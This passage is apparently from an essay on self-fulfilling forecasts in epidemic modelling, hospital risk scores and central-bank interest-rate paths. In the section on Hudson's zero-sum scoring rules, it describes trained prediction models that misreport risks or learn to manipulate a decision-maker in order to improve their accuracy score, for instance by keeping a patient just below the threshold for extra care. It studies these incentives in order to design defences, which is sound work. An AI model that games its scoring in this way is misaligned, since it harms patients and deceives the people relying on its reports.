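A second route removes the guarantee but needn't make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose that under a distancing order 100,000 people would die if the published figure for that order were zero, and that each 1,000 deaths in the figure frightens people into precautions that save 250 lives. If the team publishes a figure of x, the number of deaths is

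100,000 − 0.25x.

Publishing a forecast of 100,000 deaths leads to 75,000. The only correct figure is 80,000, a fixed point, because publishing it leads to 80,000 deaths. So the forecaster still has to do the circular calculation that the conditional forecast was supposed to avoid, and she may have to do it once for every response.

This second route was possible in Britain. Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe a rule that lets a household meet one other person at a time. Someone can obey it by seeing a different friend every night or by seeing the same friend all winter. People who have just read an alarming projection are more likely to keep to the same friend, so the rule's effect depends partly on what modellers have published. A separate analysis of the Imperial model found that the model's results are especially sensitive to the number of contacts people keep under distancing.

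One way to restore forecast-invariance is to specify the response more precisely, as Ferguson and colleagues largely did. Their distancing scenario specifies that people cut their contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and their contacts at work by 25%. Their isolation scenario assumes that 70% of households comply, and their quarantine scenario that 50% do. With contacts fixed in this way, publishing the projection can do little to change the outcome. But a minister who orders people to keep their distance can't dictate a 75% cut in contacts. She has to guess how far people will comply, and their compliance may depend on the projection.

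Forecast-invariance can also fail through a hidden factor, even if there is no second route. Suppose the virus is equally likely to be severe or mild, and ministers know which from hospital data that the forecaster hasn't seen. With distancing, the chance that hospitals are overwhelmed is 30% if the virus is severe and 10% if it is mild. After an alarming forecast, ministers order distancing in either case, so the chance given an order is 20%. After a reassuring forecast, they order it only if they know the virus is severe, so the chance given an order is 30%. The two figures differ because the forecast changes which epidemics lead to an order, even though it changes neither the virus nor the effect of distancing.

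Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention that researchers forecasting for Germany and Poland took another approach and looked only a short way ahead. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that new measures take two to three weeks to show up in hospital numbers. A forecast of next week's admissions therefore has almost no time to affect them, so the forecaster can report a single number. But such a forecast comes too late to help anyone decide whether to close schools.

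### Accuracy or effect

Van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is too narrow a test for a model like Imperial's. They compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If he changes them and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor for having warned him. A model that helps to improve the course of an epidemic has likewise succeeded in one respect, even if its projection doesn't come true.

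They add that people may count a model's effects for or against it afterwards, but modellers shouldn't build, choose or release a model in order to produce those effects. They call doing so "wishful modelling". They also accept that some effects are bad. For example, people may see that deaths fell far short of a well-known projection and decide that the disease was never serious.

Winsberg and his co-author Stephanie Harvard reject even the idea that changing behaviour could be one of a model's purposes. They think modellers have a duty to state what a model is for and to check that it is adequate for that purpose. As Ortmann reports their argument, closing schools and keeping people apart do harm as well as good, and reasonable people disagree about whether these measures are worth it. A modeller who publishes a worst case to make people act decides that question for them while appearing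 only to inform them. Winsberg and Harvard call this "a serious threat to democratic decision making".

Their objection applies more to Report 9's recommendation than to its projection of 510,000 deaths. The report states the assumptions behind the projection and gives lower figures for other responses, so a reader who thinks distancing does too much harm can still use it. The recommendation is harder to defend, because Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time" even though they wrote that they hadn't considered the ethical or economic implications of either suppression or mitigation. They may have meant only that the alternatives would overwhelm the hospitals. But Winsberg and Harvard want the public and its representatives to decide questions like whether a country should prevent that whatever it has to give up.

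The cost of the response has led to calls for outside scrutiny. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* compares the £410 billion that the UK government spent on these and other measures with the yearly budget of £129 billion for the health service in England. The comparison shows how much money can depend on a projection, though it was the government that decided to spend it. An ethics committee would have had to work fast, because ministers were using the results before the public saw them.

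One reply to Winsberg and Harvard is that it can be legitimate for a model to aim at changing the thing it describes. *Austinian model evaluation* gives the example of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for markets such as auctions. However, a government that hires an auction designer knows it is paying for a change, while someone who reads a projected death toll in a newspaper expects information.

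Ortmann objects to the restriction proposed by van Basshuysen and colleagues. The doctor in their example intends her warning to have an effect, since she gives it in the hope that the patient will change his habits. A scientist who expects her projection to change behaviour can't ignore that expectation, because she would then be presenting something people can alter as if it were fixed. Ortmann argues that steering people isn't always paternalistic, and that when scientists can't avoid a paternalistic choice, it must be possible to justify making one. That may be true, but it doesn't tell them which choice to make. Imperial's team could also reduce the problem by publishing figures for several responses, though even a full table would steer readers a little, because listing deaths and hospital beds draws attention away from lost schooling and work.

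A model's effects are also hard to judge, for the same reason its accuracy is. To know how much good the paper did, we would need to know how many people would have died if the team hadn't published it, and neither the table nor the record contains that number. This is easy to miss in the doctor analogy because we already have good evidence from many other patients that giving up smoking prevents heart attacks.

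Van Basshuysen and colleagues also suggest building people's reactions into the model itself, which they consider less problematic. In Ortmann's sketch of such a model, the number of infections depends partly on behaviour, and behaviour depends on the predicted number of infections. A forecast that satisfies both conditions is a fixed-point report. Ortmann objects that the data for this may not exist, that readers may react to the new model in ways it leaves out, and that modellers who choose it still choose the outcome that comes with it. Also, a minister who reads only that 80,000 people will die once everyone has reacted to the news can't tell how many would die if she cancelled the distancing order.

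*Performative Power in Science* treats influence as a problem when it is too concentrated, so that one scientist, or a group with uniform views, affects society more than the quality of their evidence warrants. On this view, it can be better for more projections to affect what people do. Similarly, in the market of small traders, dividing influence over the forecast weakened each trader's reason to distort it. In March 2020, projections from several independent teams might have made ministers less dependent on Imperial's, though teams that shared Imperial's assumptions about the virus would have pushed ministers in the same direction.

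## Hospital risk scores that change treatment

Unlike Imperial's team, which had a single epidemic to project, a hospital makes thousands of similar forecasts a year and can compare them with what happened. That comparison can mislead if the forecasts decide who gets treatment. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Suppose a computer model has to report a single chance of death for such a patient.

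| Number on the chart | What it represents | Extra care | Actual chance of death | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Risk without extra care | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 20% | Risk with extra care | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | Score-optimal report | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| Anything above 70% | Welfare-optimal report | Yes | 20% | Over 0.41 |

No number is a fixed point, because every forecast up to 70% leads to a 90% chance of death and every higher one leads to 20%. The counterfactual report is 90% if the staff wouldn't give extra care without a score, but lower if a nurse might see the patient getting worse and fetch help anyway. A model that maximizes its accuracy score reports exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care, and the patient will probably die. According to Hudson, a model trained by gradual correction would never settle on one forecast, because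 its forecasts would keep crossing the 70% line.

If a unit gave extra care in proportion to the reported risk, p, there would be a fixed-point report. For example, if the chance of death were 0.9 − 0.7p, that report would be about 53%. It would be true, but the patient would get only about half of the extra care, while a report of 100% would get her all of it.

The doctor needs both figures, 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Like the epidemic forecasts for each response, both stay correct whatever score appears in the chart, provided the score affects the patient only through the extra care (forecast-invariance). Few hospital models report both.

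### What past records measure

Researchers usually fit a risk model to the records of past patients, and doctors had already treated many of those patients. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the result of ignoring those treatments a risk "under current care". If a share t of similar past patients got the treatment, the model learns

r = t × r₁ + (1 − t) × r₀,

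where r₁ is the death rate among those who got it and r₀ the rate among those who didn't.

The best-known example is a model for patients with pneumonia. Its developers wanted to find patients whose risk of death was low enough for treatment at home. The model gave low risks to people with asthma, because hospitals had often treated them intensively and most had done well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of past patients with asthma got intensive treatment and 5% of them died, while 25% of the others with asthma died. The model then learns a risk of 7% for patients with asthma. If it gives most other patients a risk of 10%, and the hospital sends home everyone below 8%, the patients with asthma will go home while most others stay. About a quarter of those sent home with asthma will die, if the past patients who didn't get intensive treatment were typical.

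QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the same problem. It estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored statins that people started during those years. Someone may get a low score because people like her later began taking the drug.

Adding treatment to the model as one more predictor doesn't necessarily help. The PREDICT model, based on over 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether a person takes blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes the medication, and the model predicted an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. This doesn't mean she should stop taking it. People who take the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure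 in the past, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out.

Fitting a model only to untreated patients, or only to treated ones, has the same flaw. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should get it.

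### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The remedy is to estimate what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Statisticians call this prediction under interventions. It differs from comparing people who happened to get each treatment, as invented figures for the blood-pressure example show. Suppose half of the women like this one have had high blood pressure before.

| History | Share on medication | Risk on medication | Risk off medication |
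|---|---|---|---|
| Past high blood pressure | 80% | 12.5% | 16% |
| No past high blood pressure | 20% | 5% | 6% |

The medication lowers the risk in both groups. But 80% of the women who take it come from the high-risk group, so their average risk is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 11%. Only 20% of the women who don't take it come from that group, and their average is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8%. These are the two figures that came out of PREDICT. To predict under an intervention, the researcher weights the two groups by their share of all the women, which is half each:

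- if all of them took the medication, 0.5 × 12.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.75%;
- if none of them did, 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11%.

A doctor who knows a woman's history can use the row that applies to her.

The calculation has four requirements. First, the model has to account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Second, its other predictors must not include consequences of the treatment. In a British study of over 17 million adults, current smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. Van Geloven and colleagues think this was probably because the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and so hid part of the harm. The finding almost led policymakers in France to leave smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people. Third, whether people enter the records must not depend on both treatment and outcome, as it might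 with an infection app that attracts people who feel ill and people who rarely exercise. Fourth, the records must contain enough similar patients under each treatment.

The first requirement is the hardest to check, because a doctor may have chosen a treatment after noticing something she never wrote down. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes a compromise in which researchers take a patient's starting risk from ordinary records and the effect of treatment from trials. If the untreated risk is 10% and trials show that a drug cuts risk by a quarter, the predicted risk with the drug is 7.5%. This method still needs the patient's true untreated risk, which QRISK3 doesn't supply. The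 review also found that methods for validating such models were "still in their infancy". As with the epidemic projections, researchers can't use records to check the prediction for a treatment the patient didn't get.

### Accurate models that harm patients

An accurate model can also lead a hospital to treat the wrong people. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient at the end of life. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

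Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the patients have each kind of tumour and that the centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Model's prediction | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, but the model's discrimination, its ability to separate survivors from non-survivors, improves. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 because the policy has widened the survival gap between the two patient groups.

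Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. Their setting has one treatment, two kinds of patient in unchanging proportions, and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. The new policy treats only one kind. If that is the kind with the better prognosis, and the treatment makes neither kind worse off, the AUC can't fall, regardless of how accurate the model was on past records.

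In this setting, whoever monitors the model has to know the old policy before a change in the AUC means anything.

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Better prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Worse prognosis | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
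| Worse prognosis | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre is in the first row. If nobody got extra care before, Hudson's unit is in the last row, and a falling AUC there means that the sickest patients now die less often.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but the paper cites a real use of the same reasoning. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. This use may not harm anyone, since treatment may be futile for those patients. In the paper's simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects or large differences in effect between patients. The simulations covered only the theorem's simple setting, so they don't show how common such models are in hospitals.

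A calibration check reveals that something changed at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 30%, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% survive. The retrained model is performatively stable, and its fixed-point report is perfectly calibrated even though patients are dying for lack of treatment.

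Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on past records and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Suppose the model predicts 50% survival for a group. If it was calibrated on past records, half the group survived under the old policy, and if it is still calibrated, half survive under the new one. Either the group's treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on survival. So if a hospital brought in a score to save lives, good calibration afterwards is a warning sign. In Hudson's unit, if the score worked, only 20% of the patients given a 90% risk of death would die. Someone who "corrected" their score to 20% would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

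This result depends on the model giving each kind of patient a separate score. If several kinds share a score, gains for some can cancel losses for others, and the model may look calibrated even though its use has changed many patients' outcomes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both recommend monitoring models in use, but mainly for predictive performance, and these results call that kind of monitoring into question. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) review guidance available by 2024, citing principles that the FDA issued in 2021 and 2023 and a reflection paper from the EMA. The journal version of April 2025 still calls for a change in standard practice. *From algorithms to action* (2022) raises a similar objection to the criteria of the American Joint Committee on Cancer, because a model can meet all of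 them without anyone knowing whether it improves treatment.

The preprint recommends a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and others none, then compares their patients' outcomes. Unlike a comparison of outcomes before and after the hospital adopted the model, this separates the model's effect from other changes in care. It also doesn't require deciding whether the model's predictions were true.

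### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

After a cardiac arrest, a forecast of death can come true because doctors act on it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old who stays in a coma after doctors restart his heart. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his family and doctors agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but his death can't confirm the prognosis, because he would have died without life support even if the prognosis had been wrong.

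Suppose doctors withdraw life support whenever the predicted chance of recovery is below 1%, and a patient would have a 15% chance if support continued. If the forecast is 15%, the doctors continue support and the forecast is correct. If the forecast is 0%, they withdraw support and the patient dies, so that forecast is also correct. The expected squared error is 0.1275 for the 15% forecast and zero for the 0% forecast, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy prefers to report 0%.

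In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often doctors withdraw life support from patients who might have recovered. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another arrest, so nobody knows how they would have done with full support.

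Thirty-eight experts reviewed these deaths in groups of three or four. Each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought so | Cases where every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
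| At least 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's main result is the 63.8%, but this figure counts a case if even one expert put the chance at 1%, so a larger panel would probably have produced a higher figure. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had formed their judgement in hospitals where patients with bad signs often die after treatment is withdrawn, so their estimates may contain the same bias that the study was meant to measure.

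Other researchers have followed patients whose life support continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) enrolled people in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after their arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose life support was withdrawn within four weeks, lost track of nine, and analysed 101. After a year, 68 of them had died or were seriously disabled. The researchers looked at tests of eye reflexes, brain waves, the brain's response to a nerve stimulus, and a blood marker of nerve damage.

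Within the first week, 15 patients had at least two bad results, and one of them did well. By two weeks, 16 did, and none of them did well. Likewise, in larger studies in South Korea and Italy that also limited the effect of withdrawal, no pair of recommended tests wrongly predicted a poor outcome. But with only 16 patients here, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a good outcome reaches about 21%. The treating doctors also knew the results, which could have influenced later care.

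Goetze and colleagues found that the 39 patients they had left out did not resemble those who recovered. The excluded patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly with continued support. A model fitted to the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. This makes it less likely that many of the excluded patients would have recovered, if the tests mean the same thing in both groups.

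The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Two bad results late in the second week seem to predict a poor outcome reliably, but fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did poorly had them. Doctors who withdraw support earlier, or on weaker evidence, can't rely on that finding. In Goetze and colleagues' study, each patient's first brain-wave recording wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 10% of those who did well, compared with none for the last recording within two weeks.

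Guideline bodies have responded mainly by asking doctors to wait and to combine tests. The European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine look for at least two abnormal results among six kinds of test. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* warns that self-fulfilling predictions can bias this procedure too. The US-based Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying withdrawal for at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review. In Elmer and colleagues' data, a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours, so 72 hours can only be a minimum. A quarter of withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours.

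The protocol for a trial of fever treatment, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, also separates the forecast from the decision. Doctors must not withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours, and the outside physician who makes that assessment does not recommend whether to withdraw it. This removes one reason to bias the forecast, though the treating team still acts on it.

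### Misreporting the treatment not chosen

A hospital that asks for a separate risk under each treatment creates a new incentive problem, because it can score only the figure for the treatment it chooses. Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Suppose the actions are treatments and a doctor always picks the one with the higher predicted chance. An honest adviser leads her to the first. Under the logarithmic rule, his expected score is then ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If he claims that the first treatment works only 20% of the time and reports the second truthfully, she picks the second. His expected score rises to about −0.56, because failure of the second treatment is easier to predict. She never finds out that he lied, because she never tries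 the first treatment.

Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single adviser reports to someone who always picks the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its user doesn't have to put a value on each one.

In Hudson's intensive-care example, an honest predictor reports that a patient has a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The unit gives the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor falsely reports a 95% chance of death with care, the unit withholds it, and the expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The 90% forecast that gets scored is accurate, but the patient's chance of death is now 90% instead of 20%.

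Earlier researchers had proposed two ways around the problem. Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. A hospital would then sometimes have to withhold care that it believed would save a life. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the adviser choose the action and pay the adviser in proportion to how good the result is. That could work if only survival mattered, but otherwise the hospital would also have to put numbers on disability and pain.

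### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors for both figures and pay each one for being more accurate than the other. If the chosen treatment leads to a chance of death q, and the predictors had reported a and b for it, the first predictor's expected score under squared error is

(b − q)² − (a − q)²,

and the second's is the same with the sign reversed. Each predictor's expected error also contains q(1 − q), the part that depends on how hard the outcome is to predict. Both have the same amount of it, so it cancels, and making a patient's death more certain no longer earns either of them anything.

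The unit also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable of the two predictions for each treatment and then chooses the treatment that looks best. Hudson (2024), the preprint, calls this an optimistic rule. It gives one predictor a way to profit from exposing the other's lies:

- Suppose both claim that 95% of patients die with extra care, so the unit withholds it. Each scores zero. If one switches to the true 20%, the unit believes it and gives the care, and the honest predictor gains 0.75² − 0 = 0.5625.
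- Suppose both claim that only 5% die without extra care. The unit again withholds it. If one switches to the true 90%, the unit still believes the other, but the honest predictor gains 0.85² − 0 = 0.7225.

So neither pair of lies is an equilibrium, a state in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson's theorem extends this result to two or more predictors, any finite set of actions and any symmetric, strictly proper rule. Honest reporting is always an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. A second theorem shows that no symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form guarantees the same results.

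The guarantee is weaker for treatments the unit doesn't choose. Both predictors could report the risk without extra care as 95% instead of 90% without losing anything. Hudson shows that the unit can get honest figures for more treatments by choosing among them at random, and that it can limit the random choice to treatments it would be willing to use. It therefore never has to withhold care it knows a patient needs.

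The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one knows less, the other may have a reason to steer again. Suppose the second predictor always says 50% and the unit uses the average of the two forecasts. If the first reports honestly, the unit gives extra care, and the first beats its rival by 0.3² = 0.09. If the first instead reports a 95% risk with extra care, the average is 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the unit withholds the care. The first then wins by 0.4² = 0.16, because the rival's 50% is further from the true risk for patients who don't get the care. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but also the same mistakes. If both had learned from records in which doctors always withdrew life support after a certain test result, neither could correct the other's estimate of what happens when support continues.

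Another danger is that "extra care" covers many different things, so a gloomy forecast might lead staff to give it less diligently. The forecast would then affect the outcome again, even after the unit had made its choice. Hudson proposes defining the options in more detail. A search that repeatedly halves the set of options would need only about ten comparisons for 1,000 treatment plans.

Hudson compared zero-sum scoring with ordinary training on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better predicted results. Hudson designed the training so that predictors could profit from influencing the decision. Ordinary training produced the best accuracy on the chosen actions, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the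 decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved, and the decision-maker ended up with better results.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate and compared three remedies: competition with an identical copy, competition between two slightly different versions of the same model, and ordinary training with the gain from influence removed. The slightly different versions stopped manipulating fastest and gave the decision-maker the best results, though their advantage was statistically significant only over the third method. Hudson's experiments used no hospital data, and the simulated decision-maker always responded to predictions by the same formula, whereas doctors may not.

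## Central bank forecasts that depend on the bank's own decisions

In Hudson's intensive-care unit, the predictors supply the forecasts and the staff choose the treatment. A central bank both publishes an inflation forecast and sets the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that influences mortgages, business loans and, after a year or two, prices. To forecast inflation, the bank has to assume something about its own future decisions. Readers of the forecast also form expectations about those decisions and act on them before the bank decides.

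Central banks have based their forecasts on one of three assumptions about the interest rate they set: that it will stay where it is, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the path the bank itself intends. Rosenberg, then a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, compared them in January 2007 in *Riksbank to introduce own path for the repo rate*.

### One economy, three inflation forecasts

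Imagine a country with a policy rate of 3% and an inflation target of 2%. Let a be the average rate the bank sets over the next two years, and e the average rate people expect when they take out loans and agree wages and prices. Inflation at the end of the two years, in percent, is

4 − 0.5(a − 3) − 0.5(e − 3).

People currently expect an average rate of 4%, and the bank intends to set 5%.

| Convention | Rate assumed for both a and e | Inflation forecast | Closest standard |
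|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3% | 4% | No-response number |
| Market path | 4% | 3% | None: it assumes the response that traders expect |
| Bank's own path | 5% | 2% | Fixed-point report, if people believe the path |

None of these is the counterfactual report, which would be 2.5%, the inflation that would result if the bank published nothing and set 5% as it intended while people went on expecting 4%.

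The constant-rate forecast resembles Imperial's forecast of 510,000 deaths because it leaves out the response it is meant to inform. A forecast of 4% inflation makes it obvious that the bank has to raise its interest rate. But the constant-rate assumption is hard to apply consistently. If people expect the bank to raise the rate to 4% and it stays at 3%, inflation will be 3.5%. The published forecast of 4% inflation assumes that people also expect the rate to stay at 3%.

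The market-path forecast is correct only if traders have guessed the bank's decisions correctly. Had they expected 5%, the bank would have published 2%, and the forecast would have been a fixed point because nobody would have had a reason to revise anything. When traders guess wrong, readers can learn from the forecast because the bank doesn't expect it to come true. They see 3%, know that the bank wants 2%, and conclude that it will set rates above 4%. Suppose that traders close half the remaining gap to 5% after each quarterly forecast and that nothing else changes. Their expectation then rises from 4% to 4.5% and then 4.75%, while the published inflation forecast falls from 3% to 2.5% and then 2.25%. This is the same repeated correction that the water utility's engineer attempted.

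Unlike the engineer, a bank that forecasts its own rate path can make the forecast come true by doing what it said, so many forecasts are self-consistent. An average rate of 4% with inflation of 3% would also be correct if people believed it and the bank carried it out. The bank uses its inflation target to choose among such pairs, so its own path is the welfare-optimal choice among fixed points, with the target as the measure of welfare. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target in a public letter every year, whereas the designers of LawZero's Scaffold would have to write their own criteria for a choice like this.

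As in Grunberg and Modigliani's commodity market, the self-consistent forecast depends on how far people believe it. Suppose their expectations move only halfway from 4% towards the rate the bank publishes. If the bank publishes and sets 5%, people expect 4.5%, and inflation is 2.25%. To bring inflation to 2%, the bank would have to publish and set about 5.33%.

### Why some banks publish their own path

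According to Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand was the first to publish forecasts of its own interest rate, in 1997, and Norges Bank followed in 2005. *Norges Bank’s endogenous interest rate path and its impact on interest rate expectations* (Syrstad and Rime, 2014) adds the Riksbank in 2007 and the Czech National Bank in 2009. Norges Bank describes its forecast interest rate path as conditional guidance and normally publishes it with matching forecasts for output and inflation. As the bank revises the path, market participants learn how the bank responds to news.

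The Riksbank tried all three conventions. In *Monetary policy and the Riksbank's communication*, Rosenberg recalls that assuming a constant interest rate kept communication simple while the bank was building trust in its inflation target, but the assumption was usually unrealistic and gave people no idea where rates were heading. The Riksbank switched to market expectations in autumn 2005, but Rosenberg explains that the resulting forecasts still didn't necessarily show what the bank thought most probable. Market rates are also an unclear guide to what traders expect, according to Wickman-Parak in *The Riksbank and monetary policy*, because they include compensation for risk that varies over time.

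Rosenberg's main reason for publishing the Riksbank's own interest-rate path was that it would make expectations easier to steer. In a sense, that makes the path an outcome-optimizing report. But unlike the water utility that falsely announces a 100% chance of a shortage, the Riksbank wanted to steer people towards an accurate view of what it intended to do.

She also answered several objections. One was that six board members would have to agree on a path, although each votes individually on the rate. Another was that the public might treat any departure from the path as a failure. A third was that traders might copy the bank instead of doing their own research, and the bank would then learn nothing new from market prices. Rosenberg found this last objection unconvincing, and traders in Norway have continued to form their own views. In early 2025, Norges Bank's committee noted that market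 rates were above its previous path.

### The Bernanke review and the missing central forecast

The Bank of England kept the market path for its main forecast and published a second version with a constant rate. After inflation surged, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) also compared the Bank with six other central banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses market rates too, but its staff are responsible for the forecast and policymakers don't formally approve it.

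Bernanke found several faults in the market path. The committee may disagree with it, and a surprising decision immediately shifts market rates, making the published assumption out of date. The path may also be stale because the bank averages prices over a period that normally ends a week before the meeting. Finally, market rates reflect the average of what might happen, including unlikely extremes, while the bank's main forecast is for the most likely outcome.

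In November 2022 the Bank of England forecast a long recession, largely because it assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, which was probably higher than the committee itself expected. The recession didn't happen. The bank had stated its assumption, but Bernanke warns that when media reports leave out such conditions, the public may become too pessimistic and change its behaviour. A projection can therefore affect the economy even if the forecaster doesn't believe it.

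The committee could adjust the inflation figure until it matches what it really expects. In the invented country, it would publish 2% inflation alongside the market's 4% interest rate path. Readers would then conclude that a rate of 4% was enough to bring inflation to 2%. If they went on expecting 4% and the bank set 5%, inflation would be 2.5%. Bernanke considers this the least attractive of his options because it sends markets an inaccurate signal about rates.

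In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, writes that the committee sometimes made quite large adjustments of this kind to signal the right policy when the market path took forecast inflation too far from the target. Readers then had to work out what rates the bank really had in mind, which he calls a "convoluted fixed-point problem".

Bernanke recommended giving the central forecast less prominence and publishing selected scenarios, including some with different rate paths. He left for later the question of whether the bank should publish its own rate path, because it would strongly guide markets and the committee might sometimes prefer to give no guidance. His scenarios are conditional forecasts, but they are hard to make forecast-invariant. In the invented country, a rate of 5% leads to inflation of 2% if people expect that rate and 2.5% if they still expect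 a rate of 4%. A rate scenario therefore also has to state what rates people expect.

The Bank of England committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. The bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) accounted for how much assumptions such as the market path had contributed to past errors, so that staff could focus on faults in their models. That April, with energy prices rising because of a conflict in the Middle East, the bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor says this had happened only once before in recent memory, in May 2020.

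Neither the staff nor the committee as a whole had offered any of the three scenarios as a best guess. According to ActionForex's *Bank of England Review*, the bank's models implied one, two or several rate rises depending on the scenario, and the governor avoided saying how likely each scenario was. This let the bank avoid publishing a number it didn't believe. But a family choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage needs to know which scenario to plan for, and the bank could judge that better than they could. In November, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again gave a single figure for expected inflation, around 5% by the middle of 2027.

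### Whether markets believe the path, and whether it comes true

Bernanke writes that the paths published in New Zealand, Norway and Sweden clearly influence market expectations. Staff at the three banks told him that traders treat the paths as forecasts and sometimes disagree with them. The size of the influence is hard to measure because banks tend to publish their paths together with a rate decision and new economic forecasts, and traders react to all of them at once.

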